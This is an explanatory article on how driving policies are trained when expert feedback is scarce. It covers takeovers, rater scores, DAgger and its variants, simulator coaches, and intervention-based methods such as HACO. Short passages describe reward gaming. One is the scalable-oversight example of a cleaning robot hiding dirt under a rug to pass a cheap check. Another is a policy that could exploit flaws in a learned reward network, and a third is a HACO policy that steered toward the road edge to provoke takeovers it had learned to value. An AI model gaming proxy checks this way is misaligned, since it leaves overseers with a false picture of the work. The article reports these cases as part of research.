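# Sparse and expensive human feedback in autonomous driving, and the cheap signals used in its place

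## Why is expert judgement of driving so scarce?

An automated driving system steers, brakes and accelerates a car by itself. In many current systems, a machine-learned program called the *policy* turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into driving actions. Developers train the policy on examples, scores, or both. The best scores would be *expert judgements*, assessments by qualified people who have looked carefully at what the car did, but these experts can review only a small fraction of the driving. For the rest, developers use *proxy signals*, which are cheap measurements that agree only partly with expert judgement.

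A car on a narrow two-way street comes up behind a delivery van that has stopped in its lane with its hazard lights on. The car can wait, or it can move partly into the oncoming lane, pass the van and return, which engineers call nudging. The policy outputs a *trajectory*, the path and speed of the car over the next few seconds. In one trajectory, the car swings out early and slows down in case somebody steps out in front of the van. In another, it follows almost the same path at twice the speed. The policy replans many times a second, so an eight-second nudge contains dozens of plans, most of them small corrections to the one before.

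The simplest way to train such a policy is *imitation learning*, in which it copies recorded human driving. For example, developers take a log of a person passing a van and adjust the policy until its trajectory is close to the person's. Nobody has to judge the driving, and recordings accumulate as fast as people drive. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, wrote in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it used to rely heavily on high-quality manual driving of this kind.

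But a log records only one response to each situation. If the recorded driver waited behind the van, a policy that nudges past it perfectly well will score badly, because its path ends far from the recorded one. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Waymo's open dataset of difficult scenes, objects that the usual distance measures compare a plan with a single recorded future, although several futures may be reasonable. These measures can also give a bad path a good score. A path thirty centimetres nearer the van than the human's would score well, but it may be too close if someone is about to open the van's door.

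In *reinforcement learning*, the policy learns by trial and error to increase a *reward*, a number that scores its behaviour. It tries edging past the van and receives, say, plus one for getting past, minus ten for touching the van and a small deduction for harsh braking. Training then makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. The policy can discover ways of passing that are not in any driver's recordings. But somebody has to supply the reward, because no instrument on the car measures whether it passed the van sensibly.

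Developers also need to test the policies they train. In an *open-loop test*, the policy receives recorded data and outputs a trajectory, which has no effect on the recording. Waymo, in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), likened this to "stepping into a video replay". An oncoming cyclist keeps riding as she did when she was recorded, even if the car would now be across her path. In a *closed-loop test*, in a simulator or on the road, the policy's actions change what happens next, and the cyclist can brake or swerve. A person can then judge the consequences of the policy's plan as well as the plan itself, which is all an open-loop test provides.

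### Who judges, and when

The only expert present at the time is the safety driver, who sits in the car during testing and takes control if something looks wrong. Waymo calls them autonomous specialists and trains them to concentrate on overseeing the system, since they do none of the steering or route planning in autonomous testing. Safety drivers give their judgement immediately, through a *takeover* (also called an intervention or disengagement), but a takeover gives little detail. If the safety driver grabs the wheel halfway past the van, the log records when she did it, but not whether she was worried about the gap, the speed, or a pedestrian the sensors had missed.

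Takeovers are also infrequent. Using California state data, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog counted 244 in the 157,561 miles that the developer Nuro drove in 2025, or one every 646 miles. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is about 32 hours of driving, in which a policy that renewed its plan ten times a second would make more than a million plans. Many takeovers are precautionary, because companies tell safety drivers to act on any doubt, according to *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, an older commentary on the state's figures. California has since stopped requiring companies to report takeovers. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules that the old reports mixed in routine interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety.

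A safety driver could give more feedback during the drive, but this carries some risk because every remark takes attention away from the road. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the operator's duties included watching diagnostic messages and "tagging events of interest for subsequent review", according to a federal report quoted by KJZZ (2018), a local radio station. Lina Karam, an engineering professor at Arizona State University, told the station that this contradicted the company's reliance on an attentive operator.

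Trained raters work from recordings. Those who rated Waymo's open dataset moved back and forth through 20-second clips and could check a proposed path past an obstacle against what other road users did next. They scored whole trajectories from 0 to 10. These scores reflect far more thought than a driver can give before grabbing the wheel, but they come long after the drive.

Engineers usually start from an event that someone or something has already flagged. Dmitri Dolgov, then head of Waymo's self-driving technology, wrote in a post on the company's 2016 data, quoted by Automotive Fleet, that for each takeover his team could build hundreds and sometimes thousands of related scenes in simulation, varying the position and speed of other road users, to find the root cause. Engineers don't have time to review everything a fleet does. Waymo now uses an automated "Critic" to examine the millions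 of road miles its cars cover each week, so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. If the Critic fails to flag a poor nudge, an engineer may never see it unless a rider or a neighbour complains.

Crash investigators are the last to give their judgement. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the year after the death. In January 2026 it opened an inquiry into Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. It expected to publish a preliminary report within 30 days and the final report in 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. There are also few collisions to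 investigate. By January 9, 2026, the California DMV (2026) had received 915 collision reports involving autonomous vehicles.

A case similar to the van scene shows what makes judging driving slow. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a girl who was running across the street to her school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported within the week that, according to the first official account, she had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact, and that by its own model a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, instead wanted to know how the car was meant to behave near a school at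 that time of day.

By March the NTSB had video from a school camera and from the car, and the account of the collision had changed. *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (Land Line, 2026) reports that, according to the preliminary findings, the girl had got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a junction and crossed in front of it. The hard braking may well have been good driving, but the investigators had not yet ruled on whether 17 miles an hour was a sensible speed beside that queue. A reward for the braking alone would teach a policy to react quickly, but not to approach slowly.

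Most experts judge driving afterwards because they need to know what happened and the car cannot wait for them. A person can be consulted on the spot, but they can answer wrongly. In one of the Austin cases, on January 12, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, Land Line reported from the same preliminary findings.

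### How little of the driving is hard

Driving worth an expert's judgement is hard to find, which limits how far experts' hours go. Most driving is uneventful, and the difficult rest is in what engineers call the *long tail*, the many kinds of situation that are each very rare. Xu and colleagues ran automatic filters over a recent set of Waymo logs covering 6,391,012 miles, looking for such things as construction zones, animals on the road, pedestrians hidden from view, and nudges around a blocked vehicle. The filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. People then reviewed what was left and kept about 30% of it, discarding scenes that turned out to be ordinary. That leaves about 0.03% of the driving, which works out to a little over 2,000 miles.

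At 0.03%, a rater who watched the logs from the beginning would sit through some 3,000 miles for each mile of the kind Waymo was looking for. That would be too expensive, so automatic filters come first. The 0.03% therefore depends partly on the filters. Reviewers saw only what the filters kept, so any strange scene that matched none of the criteria went uncounted, and a company with different criteria would get a different share. Still, the count would have to be far too low for hard scenes to be common. An expert's opinion can still be useful on the remaining miles, where a policy may brake clumsily or hesitate behind a van.

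Even after this filtering, only part of the dataset has ratings. Waymo divided the 4,021 segments it kept into 2,037 for training, 479 for validation (checking a policy during development) and 1,505 for testing. It released the ratings for the validation segments and used the ratings for the test segments to score a public competition. The training segments came with recorded driving but no ratings.

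### Ratings that go stale

The scarcity of ratings would be less of a problem if each rating stayed useful, as labels do in image recognition, where people label a collection of photographs once and any number of later models can learn from it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explained in his essay *Efficient feedback* why this kind of reuse fails when people rate what a system does instead of showing it what to do. If a system can produce many different outputs, ratings of one system's outputs are of little use for judging another's, and the same system will produce different outputs after more training. A system that acts in the world also affects which situations it encounters, so two systems may need data about different situations.

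Suppose raters mark a policy down for passing the van too closely. Training moves its path half a metre outwards, further into the oncoming lane, where the car meets traffic that the old path never came near. The old marks are still correct, but they don't cover the new path, so the developer has to pay the raters for more. Raters can reduce the problem by marking several different trajectories for each scene, as Waymo's do, but a new plan may resemble none of them.

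Christiano listed three remedies. The developer can train a second model, now usually called a *reward model*, to predict the ratings and score the system in the raters' place. He thought this idea was straightforward but suspected that making it work well would be hard. The developer can also ask raters only about the nudges whose quality is most in doubt, and never about empty roads (*active learning*). Finally, the developer can use unrated data (*semi-supervised learning*). A model can learn how vans, doors and cyclists usually behave from millions of unrated miles, so the few ratings are needed only for learning what people think of the result.

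Recent evidence on these remedies is mixed and comes from language models. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained one model to write short stories and another to plan research, with a stronger model standing in for the human expert. They repeatedly stopped training, collected fresh expert feedback on the current outputs and updated the cheap grader. In the story task, even after they updated the grader by rewriting its instructions, it generally agreed with the expert less than it had at the start. Choosing the samples on which the grader was least consistent, or disagreed most with the expert, produced no better a grader than choosing at random. However, they chose from pools of about a hundred samples, and there is much more to gain from choosing well in a fleet's logs, where one mile in 3,000 is hard.

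AI safety researchers call the wider problem *scalable oversight*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) introduced it with the example of an office-cleaning robot. The owner cares about how satisfied she would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but she can't do that for every training run, so the robot has to learn from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that sweeps the dirt under a rug passes that check. A later survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), attributes the difficulty to two sources. Frequent human evaluation is too expensive, and some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate at all. Cost is the main difficulty in driving, since a competent rater can usually tell a good nudge from a bad one given a recording and a few minutes.

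*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a limited amount of expensive oversight will probably keep a system from doing harm in the average case but may miss rare failures. This warning applies well to cars. The paper describes a remedy that is gaining ground, which is to use cheaper AI judges that can cover far more cases but are less accurate on each.

The table ranks the signals available to a developer by roughly how much expert time each takes per second of driving judged, from most to least. Neighbouring rows could swap places depending on the circumstances. For example, a takeover costs almost nothing extra if a safety driver is in the car anyway, but a lot if the developer is paying her mainly to produce one every 646 miles.

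| Signal | Where it comes from | What the policy can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash investigation | Investigators, over months or years | Why one crash happened and what might have prevented it |
| Incident review | Engineers, after a takeover or a flagged event | The cause of one fault, with variations of the scene to practise on |
| Label on a single action | An expert who marks the right steering, braking or speed for one instant | What to do at that instant |
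| Rating of a whole manoeuvre | Trained raters with a recording | How good the nudge was overall, but not which part of it earned the mark |
| Takeover | The safety driver, on the spot | That something looked wrong at about this moment |
| Predicted rating | A reward model trained on raters' marks | An estimate of the mark a rater would give, for any number of trajectories |
| Simulator score | A program that checks for collisions, lane departures and the like | Whether the trajectory broke a written rule in a simulated scene |
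| Distance from a recorded path | Logs of human driving | How one person drove there once |

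## What does it cost to label every small action?

A policy that chooses an action ten times a second makes 36,000 choices in an hour of driving. If a person takes two seconds to mark the right steering and speed for each one, labelling that hour takes 20 hours. The eight-second nudge around the delivery van would need 80 labels.

Developers want such labels anyway, partly because they make training simple. A score of 4 out of 10 for the whole nudge doesn't show which of the 80 actions was at fault, a problem engineers call *credit assignment*, but a label on each action does. Labels can also teach a policy what to do after a mistake, which it never sees in imitation learning if it trains only on good driving.

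### Learning to recover

Good drivers swing out early to pass a van, so their recordings contain almost no examples of a car that is two metres from the van's bumper and still heading for it. A policy that copies these drivers will sometimes swing out a little late. It is then in a position that the recordings rarely show, so its next action is likely to be worse, and the errors build up. More recordings of good driving don't help much, because they show the same early swing.

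Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works like this:

1. An expert drives, and the developer trains a first policy to copy the recordings.
2. The policy drives, and the developer records every situation it gets into, including those that its own mistakes create.
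3. The expert marks the action she would have taken in each of these situations.
4. The developer adds the new labels to all the earlier data and trains the next policy on the whole collection.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds and keeps the policy that does best on separate test data.

In the van scene, step 3 supplies the missing example, a label for a car that is too close to the bumper.

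Ross and colleagues also proved a limit on how badly such a policy can do. They give each step of a drive a cost between 0 and 1. If a policy trained by plain copying departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, its expected total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. One factor of T arises because the policy can make a mistake at any of the T steps, and the other because a single mistake can leave it in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the drive. Some problems do reach this worst case.

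After enough rounds of DAgger, the excess is at most uTε plus a constant. ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. For a one-minute drive of 600 steps, with an error rate of one in 10,000 and u equal to 5, the limit is 36 for plain copying and 0.3 plus the constant for DAgger. If the drive lasts two minutes, the 36 quadruples to 144, while the 0.3 only doubles to 0.6.

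How much this helps a car depends on u. If an expert could correct any mistake within a few steps, u stays small however long the drive is. An expert could correct for swinging out slightly late, but not for hitting the van. In the worst case, u grows with the length of the drive, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain copying.

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person supplied the steering labels for a kart moving at a fixed speed along a track that floats in space. A kart trained by plain copying kept falling off no matter how many laps the person recorded, but one trained with DAgger almost never fell after five rounds and never after 15. Each round added a lap of about 1,000 labels, so 15 rounds took about 15,000. If each label took two seconds, labelling would take more than eight hours for 50 minutes of driving on a single track.

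### Labels from someone who isn't driving

A person can label much faster by moving a joystick while the policy drives, so that her movements become a continuous stream of labels. But these labels are worse because the vehicle doesn't respond to her. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) had this problem in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, where they used DAgger to teach a small drone to fly between trees. The pilot could easily tell whether the drone should go left or right, but without seeing it respond, he couldn't judge how far to turn and often turned too much. When the drone veered suddenly towards a tree, he corrected late, so the most important moment got the wrong label.

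The drone team added a line to the pilot's screen that showed roughly where his command would lead. They also let him label a replay at a third of normal speed. With these aids, the pilot no longer had to intervene after three rounds in an indoor arena, and the drone avoided over 680 trees in flights totalling more than 3 kilometres. At that replay speed, an hour of driving would take three hours to label, which is far less than 20 hours but still three times as long as the drive itself.

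Even with slow replay, people may label badly. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, had ten students teach a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student trained one policy by giving 60 demonstrations with a game controller, and another by giving 20 demonstrations and then correcting 40 of the robot's own attempts, using a mouse on half-speed video. The policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on corrections about 40%. Five of the students then tried to label recordings of their own demonstrations. Their labels had a correlation with their original actions of 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

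Poor labels may be only part of the explanation. The robot's failures also took it to places where the right action was complicated, such as backing away from the cluster, and complicated actions are harder for a policy to learn. In simulated grids with a supervisor that made no mistakes, Laskey and colleagues found that DAgger clearly beat demonstrations for simple policies, but had no advantage for policies flexible enough to represent everything the supervisor did. The kart's policy was very simple, a linear formula applied to the pixels. Its results may therefore overstate how much a person's corrections would help a modern neural network, although a ten-person pilot study with a robot arm isn't enough evidence to be sure of that for cars.

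In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) object that DAgger also wastes the expert's time on situations a good driver would never enter. HG-DAgger, a later variant, avoids some of this waste by letting the expert choose when to take over and training only on the stretches she drives.

### Judging actions instead of correcting them

Someone who can't name the right steering angle may still be able to tell that the current one is wrong. Beck, Littman and Papakipos (2019), in *ReNeg and Backseat Driver*, recorded an hour of driving in a simulator and scored the actions from −1 to 1. A person did all the driving, so no half-trained policy had to make dangerous mistakes. For 20 minutes the person drove well, and every action received a 1. For the other 40 minutes the person weaved or drove to the edge of the road and back, which supplied examples of recovery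 that good driving lacks.

The critic enters marks with a steering wheel, turning it left if the car should steer further left, and turning it more for a larger error. The researchers chose this over a slider because the mark on a slider would have to jump whenever a car that was leaving the road began to turn back. They also decided against asking the critic to turn the wheel to the exact right angle, which was too hard without seeing the car respond, as it had been for the drone pilot. A formula converts the correction, on a scale where the largest is 1, into a mark. If the car is steering left but not enough, a correction of 0.3 gives a mark of 0.7. If it is steering right when it should go left, the same correction gives −0.3.

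In training, the mark multiplies the squared difference between the policy's steering angle and the recorded one, so training moves the policy towards actions with good marks and away from those with bad marks. The resulting policy stayed on the road more than 1.5 times as long as one that copied only the well-marked actions. The task was only lane-following, though, and one version the researchers tried during tuning crashed or left the road after about 30 seconds.

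Bad marks also carry less information than corrections. Suppose the recorded driver steered to −1 when the right angle was +1, and the policy currently chooses −2. Training on the bad mark pushes the policy away from −1, which takes it further from the right angle. A label with the correct angle would avoid this problem, but people find it hard to give.

Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016), in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, made the critic's job easier still. They used the racing game Assetto Corsa, with the car at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour and no other vehicles on the road. First a person drove for two hours, and a policy learned to copy the steering keys (strong supervision). Then a person labelled about an hour of driving, some 30,000 frames, as good or bad (weak supervision), based only on whether the car was in the second lane from the right. Such a label describes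 the car's situation rather than its action, and it can stay the same for hundreds of frames in a row.

The researchers trained a network to predict the labels, and it was 97% accurate on held-out frames. They then used its output as the reward for about four days of reinforcement learning, or 3.5 million frames, which is more than a hundred frames of training per human label. When they used only a fifth of the labels, the network's accuracy fell to 66%, and a policy trained with it did worse.

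They also trained a safety network on deliberate examples of safe and unsafe driving. When it detected danger, the policy that had learned by copying took over the steering. In the first few rounds of reinforcement learning, each 15,000 frames long, a policy that started from scratch had about 117 accidents a round. One that started from the copied driving had 67, and adding the safety network reduced this to 47. Over the last two-thirds of training, the averages were 41 from scratch, 44.5 with copied driving and 23.3 with the safety network added. By then the two hours of demonstration no longer made a difference, but the safety labels still roughly halved the accidents.

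Hilleli and El-Yaniv measured driving quality mainly by the reward network's own output, so a policy that exploited a flaw in the network would also have scored well. The comparison with the copied policy also favors reinforcement learning, because the person who gave the demonstrations ignored the lane markings. A reward for staying in lane is easy to label because it leaves out so much of driving. It would penalize every nudge around the van, since the car has to leave its lane to pass.

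### A coach inside the simulator

In a simulator, a program can do the labelling instead of a person. Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on the game Super Mario Bros., where they replaced the human expert with a planning program that could read the game's internal state and try out future moves. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) later did something similar for driving in *Learning by Cheating*, using the open-source simulator CARLA.

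Their coach "cheats" by receiving a map with the exact positions of lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. The student, which is the policy they want, receives only the image from one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". The coach learned to drive from about four hours of recordings of a hand-written autopilot, and the student then learned to copy the coach. The coach therefore only has to learn how to act, and the student can concentrate on learning to see.

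The coach can label any situation the student's mistakes lead to, so DAgger's third step doesn't need a person. At every frame, it can also give the right action for each of four commands (follow the lane, turn left, turn right, go straight), not only the one the student is following. At ten frames a second, an hour of simulated driving yields 144,000 labels.

These extra labels accounted for nearly all of the improvement. A student that copied the autopilot directly completed 20% of the test routes. One that copied the coach, but only in situations from the autopilot's drives and for one command at a time, completed 16%. Adding DAgger raised this to 64%. With labels for all four commands, the student completed 96% without DAgger and 100% with it. The direct student's 20% was low partly because its recordings contained no disturbed driving, which earlier copying methods had relied on. The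 benchmark counted a route as complete if the car arrived in time, even if it had hit something.

A coach with perfect sight can still drive badly. In a newer version of CARLA, Chen and colleagues' coach completed only about 46% of the routes on a harder test, which had dense traffic and counted serious collisions as failures. Later developers built stronger coaches, some from hand-written rules and some, such as Roach, through reinforcement learning in the simulator. According to *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025), they expected better coaches to produce better students, and for a while this was true. But the students then stopped improving well short of their coaches. *Coaching a Teachable Student* (2023) had already set out to train a coach that would be easy to learn from as well as good at driving.

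Nguyen and colleagues identified three ways in which a good coach misleads its student. One is that the coach knows about things the student can't see. If a pedestrian is standing behind a van, the coach brakes for her, but the student gets only camera images of the van and a label to brake, so it can't learn the real reason. The researchers removed from the coach's input any road users and traffic lights that the student's cameras couldn't see. They also accounted for darkness and weather.

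The coach also receives error-free measurements, including the exact speed of an oncoming car, so it can pass the van with very little room to spare and never hit anything. A student that copies this from camera images will sometimes misjudge the speed and crash. The revised coach brakes for visible hazards nearby even if it predicts no collision, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it turns across their path.

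Finally, the coach has better route information. It follows a detailed line along the road, while the student received a single target point ahead. When this point lay in the next lane, the student steered hard towards it and ignored the traffic. Nguyen and colleagues gave the student three points (the previous, current and next) and changed its network to process the route together with the sensor data, instead of adding the route at the end.

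The table shows the effect of these changes on two CARLA benchmarks. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. Routes are about 2 kilometres long in Longest6 v2 and about 150 metres long in Bench2Drive.

| Student | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original coach | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Coach limited to what the student can see and measure | 34.1 | 84.9 |
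| Also takes in the route earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Also has three route points | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| *Revised coach driving by itself* | *73* | *96.8* |

The revised coach drove about as well as the original, so the student's first gain came from lessons that were easier to learn. The gains were much larger on the long routes, where errors have more time to build up and each infraction lowers the score further.

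With more sensors, a larger network and 73 hours of the coach's driving, the best student scored 62 on Longest6 v2 and 95 on Bench2Drive. A person who took two seconds per label would need 1,460 hours to label that much driving at ten labels per second of driving. But engineers had to tune the coach's rules by hand, and some of the tuning applies only to CARLA. In a town that was not in its training data, the student scored only 2.65, compared with 36.3 for the original coach.

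Nguyen and colleagues trained their student only on driving that stayed on the route, with small shifts in viewpoint, and it still struggles to get back after a larger deviation. DAgger was meant to fix this weakness, and they suggest using it or further reinforcement learning.

They also tested a camera-only version on recordings from real roads. In this test, they used the simulated data only to teach the student to recognise its surroundings, and left out the coach's actions because the coach drives differently from human drivers. On Waymo's set of difficult scenes, this raised the student's score, which is based on raters' marks, from 7.51 to 7.76. The experiment supports using simulated images to improve a car's perception, but it doesn't test whether the coach's steering and speed labels would help on a real road.

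## What can be learned from the moments when a person takes over?

A safety driver who takes the wheel also produces labels. They should be better than labels from a joystick or a replay, because the car responds to her. Suppose the policy is halfway past the delivery van and drifting towards it. The safety driver takes over, steers back to the middle of the gap, drives until the car is in its own lane again, and returns control. A developer can draw three conclusions from the log:

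- The policy's actions just before the takeover were unacceptable.
- The driver's own actions were better than the policy's.
- The earlier driving, during which she left the wheel alone, was tolerable.

Each conclusion can be wrong. The driver may have reacted late, or tolerated a pass that was too fast because nobody happened to step out. But the labels take little effort to collect, and researchers have built several training methods on them.

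### Distance driven, and rescues

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) used only the timing of takeovers, rewarding the policy for the distance the car travelled before the safety driver took control. The policy started from random parameters, received images from a single camera and trained entirely on board. It learned to follow a lane in a handful of attempts. The researchers described this as the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a real car.

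This reward is attractive because nobody had to write down what good lane-following is. However, each attempt yields only one number, which makes it hard to work out which action caused the takeover (the credit assignment problem). In lane-following the mistake is probably recent, but a bad pass around a van may begin with a late decision several seconds earlier. The number also depends on the driver, since a more nervous one might have taken over sooner.

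*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) uses the driver's actions instead. In this human-gated (HG) method, the only new labels are the actions a person takes while rescuing the policy from an unsafe situation.

Their task resembled the van scene. The car had to weave between stationary cars, spaced about 30 metres apart, on a road with two lanes in the same direction. The policy received exact distances to the lane edges and the obstacles, so it did not have to learn to detect them. A person first supplied 10,000 labels by ordinary driving. The researchers then compared three ways of adding five rounds of 2,000 labels each: more ordinary driving, DAgger, and HG-DAgger. In the last round, the HG-DAgger policy needed so little intervention that the person supplied fewer than 2,000 labels.

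In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. In the version Kelly and colleagues used, either the person or the policy was randomly given control at each step, and the policy's share grew from round to round. They suspect that the steering began to feel sluggish to the person and that this made the person's labels worse.

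They also trained and tested policies on a real car, but with simulated obstacles. A safety driver sat in the car while a second person, who could see the obstacles on a display, made the corrections with an extra steering wheel and pedals. In the test, the policy that only copied ordinary driving had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The reported rates imply that the first two policies each drove only about a kilometre. Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for more testing rather than as proof.

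The researchers also used the takeovers to set a threshold for doubt. The policy was a group of neural networks, and the researchers recorded how much the networks disagreed each time the person took over. The threshold was the average of the last quarter of these readings. In simulation, the finished policy had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in situations below the threshold, and 7.5 when it started in situations above it. A developer could use such a threshold to decide when a car should hand over to a more cautious system.

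### Turning a takeover into a score

HG-DAgger discards everything the policy did by itself. Spencer and colleagues give a small example of how this can fail. A policy can go left, into a bad position from which the expert always rescues it, or right, which avoids the problem. If the policy trains only on rescues, it can learn to perform the rescue perfectly and still go left every time. Around the van, such a policy might keep drifting towards the bumper and swerving away at the last moment.

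Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, uses all three conclusions. It trains a value function, Q(s, a), that assigns a cost to each action a in each situation s, and the policy chooses the action with the lowest cost. A threshold B separates good enough actions from bad ones. Each conclusion becomes a constraint on Q, and training penalizes Q in proportion to how far it violates the constraint.

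| What the log shows | Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The driver left the wheel alone | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| The policy acted this way just before the takeover | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| The driver chose a over every alternative a′ | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) | sum over all a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) |

The total is the first two penalties plus the third multiplied by a weight, which Spencer and colleagues set to 1. They set the threshold B to 0, since all that matters is which side of it a score falls on. Suppose an early version of the function gives 0.4 to swinging out around the van, which the driver allowed, for a penalty of 0.4. The function gives −0.2 to drifting towards the van, which made her take over, adding 0.2. It gives 0.5 to her correction and 0.3 to the only alternative, adding another 0.2. Training reduces the total of 0.8 by lowering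 the score for swinging out, raising the score for drifting, and moving the correction's score below the alternative's. This trains the policy to avoid the drift as well as to recover from it.

This is easier than finding the best way past the van, because the policy only has to find one that the driver would accept without taking over. In principle, it doesn't even need her corrections. Spencer and colleagues proved that their guarantee for staying within the good-enough region also holds if the only signal is an emergency stop.

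The developer still has to decide how much of the driving before a takeover to mark as bad. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps, or about 3 metres. Their planner looked that far ahead, and they expected a bad plan to take about that long to put the car in a bad position.

The team tested the method on a real one-tenth-scale car learning to turn right. HG-DAgger stopped having collisions after 560 steps, 223 of them driven by a person. Expert Intervention Learning needed 1,120 steps, 311 of them driven by the person, who was at the controls for about a minute. But after 24 rounds of training, the HG-DAgger policy's steering was about 60% jerkier than the other policy's. It had trained mostly on sharp corrections, and it weaved, while the Expert Intervention Learning policy had also learned from the smooth stretches when nobody intervened. In the team's simulations, Expert Intervention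 Learning also learned faster.

### An hour of watching a simulator

The next three methods have been tried only in driving simulators, video games and simulated robot tasks. Their main benchmark is MetaDrive, a simulator that generates road maps with traffic and obstacles. A person supervises the policy on one set of maps, and the researchers then count how often it reaches its destination without help on new maps.

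*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduced HACO, which needs no hand-written reward. When a person overrules the policy, training raises the value of the person's action and lowers the value of the policy's. The policy also learns to avoid takeovers through a penalty of 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two actions when each is drawn as an arrow with steering on one axis and acceleration on the other. The penalty is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions, and it applies only at the first instant of a takeover.

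Training HACO took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps. The person drove for 8,316 of those steps, or about 14 minutes, but had to watch the whole time. The trained policy reached its destination in 83% of test drives. A standard reinforcement learning method with a hand-written reward did so in 82%, but it needed a million steps and had about 2,760 collisions and other safety violations during training, compared with 30 for HACO. In CARLA, HACO and another standard method both had a success rate of only 35%, but HACO needed 8,000 steps instead of 500,000.

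Li and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the penalty for takeovers, the policy drove straight at the edge of the road. It had learned that this made a person take over, and the method assigned a high value to the person's driving. With a flat penalty of 1 for every takeover, the policy stayed at its starting point in tests. The researchers attribute this to late reactions. By the time the person takes over, the policy may already be correcting its mistake, so the penalty falls on the correction. The angle-based penalty is small in that case, because the person and the policy are steering the same way. Each of these trials ran only once, but the policy failed completely in both.

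*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo et al., 2023) simplified the scheme. Its method gives every action the person takes a fixed value of +1 and every action she overrules a fixed value of −1, then spreads these values to the driving that nobody interrupted. If an action leads to a situation where the best available action is worth 1, training moves its value to slightly below 1, and the value of the action before it slightly lower still. Swinging out early around the van gains value because it leads to a position from which a person drove well.

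The method reached its destination in 86% of test drives after 40,000 steps, of which the person drove 14,600. Without the spreading, success fell to 22%. Half of every training batch came from the person's driving, because the policy otherwise forgot short but essential manoeuvres, such as pulling away at the start. Adding the simulator's own reward did not improve results in these tests, although another method, ICoPro, combines corrections with a reward that is easy to obtain.

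*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gets several training examples from each takeover. The system predicts where the car will be over the next second if it keeps doing what it is doing, and shows this path on the screen. If the path ends in a collision, the person can take over before the car gets there. When she does, the log contains no examples of the dangerous positions she prevented. The method therefore assumes that she would also have preferred her action to the policy's at the next four predicted positions, which cover 0.4 seconds.

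Each of these assumed preferences enters training through the penalty −log σ(β[log π(a⁺|s) − log π(a⁻|s)]). π(a⁺|s) is the probability that the policy chooses the person's action in situation s, π(a⁻|s) is the probability that it repeats its own action, β is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is about 0.69 if the two actions are equally likely, and it shrinks as the person's action becomes more likely relative to the policy's own. A second penalty makes the policy copy what the person did.

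With this method, a person trained a policy in 12 minutes. Training took 10,000 steps, and the person drove for 2,900 of them. The policy succeeded in 76% of test drives. To see how much the predicted positions contributed, Cai and colleagues replaced the person with a trained program. The success rate was 81% with the assumed preferences and 42% without them. It was still 78% when a simple formula predicted the positions by treating all other road users as stationary, a mild assumption over 0.4 seconds.

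Predicting further ahead made the policy worse. A driver who steers left to clear the van will soon straighten out, so a preference for "left" becomes wrong if the method extends it too far ahead. Cai and colleagues also point out that nobody has yet tested their method on a physical robot, and that it assumes an expert who always knows the right correction.

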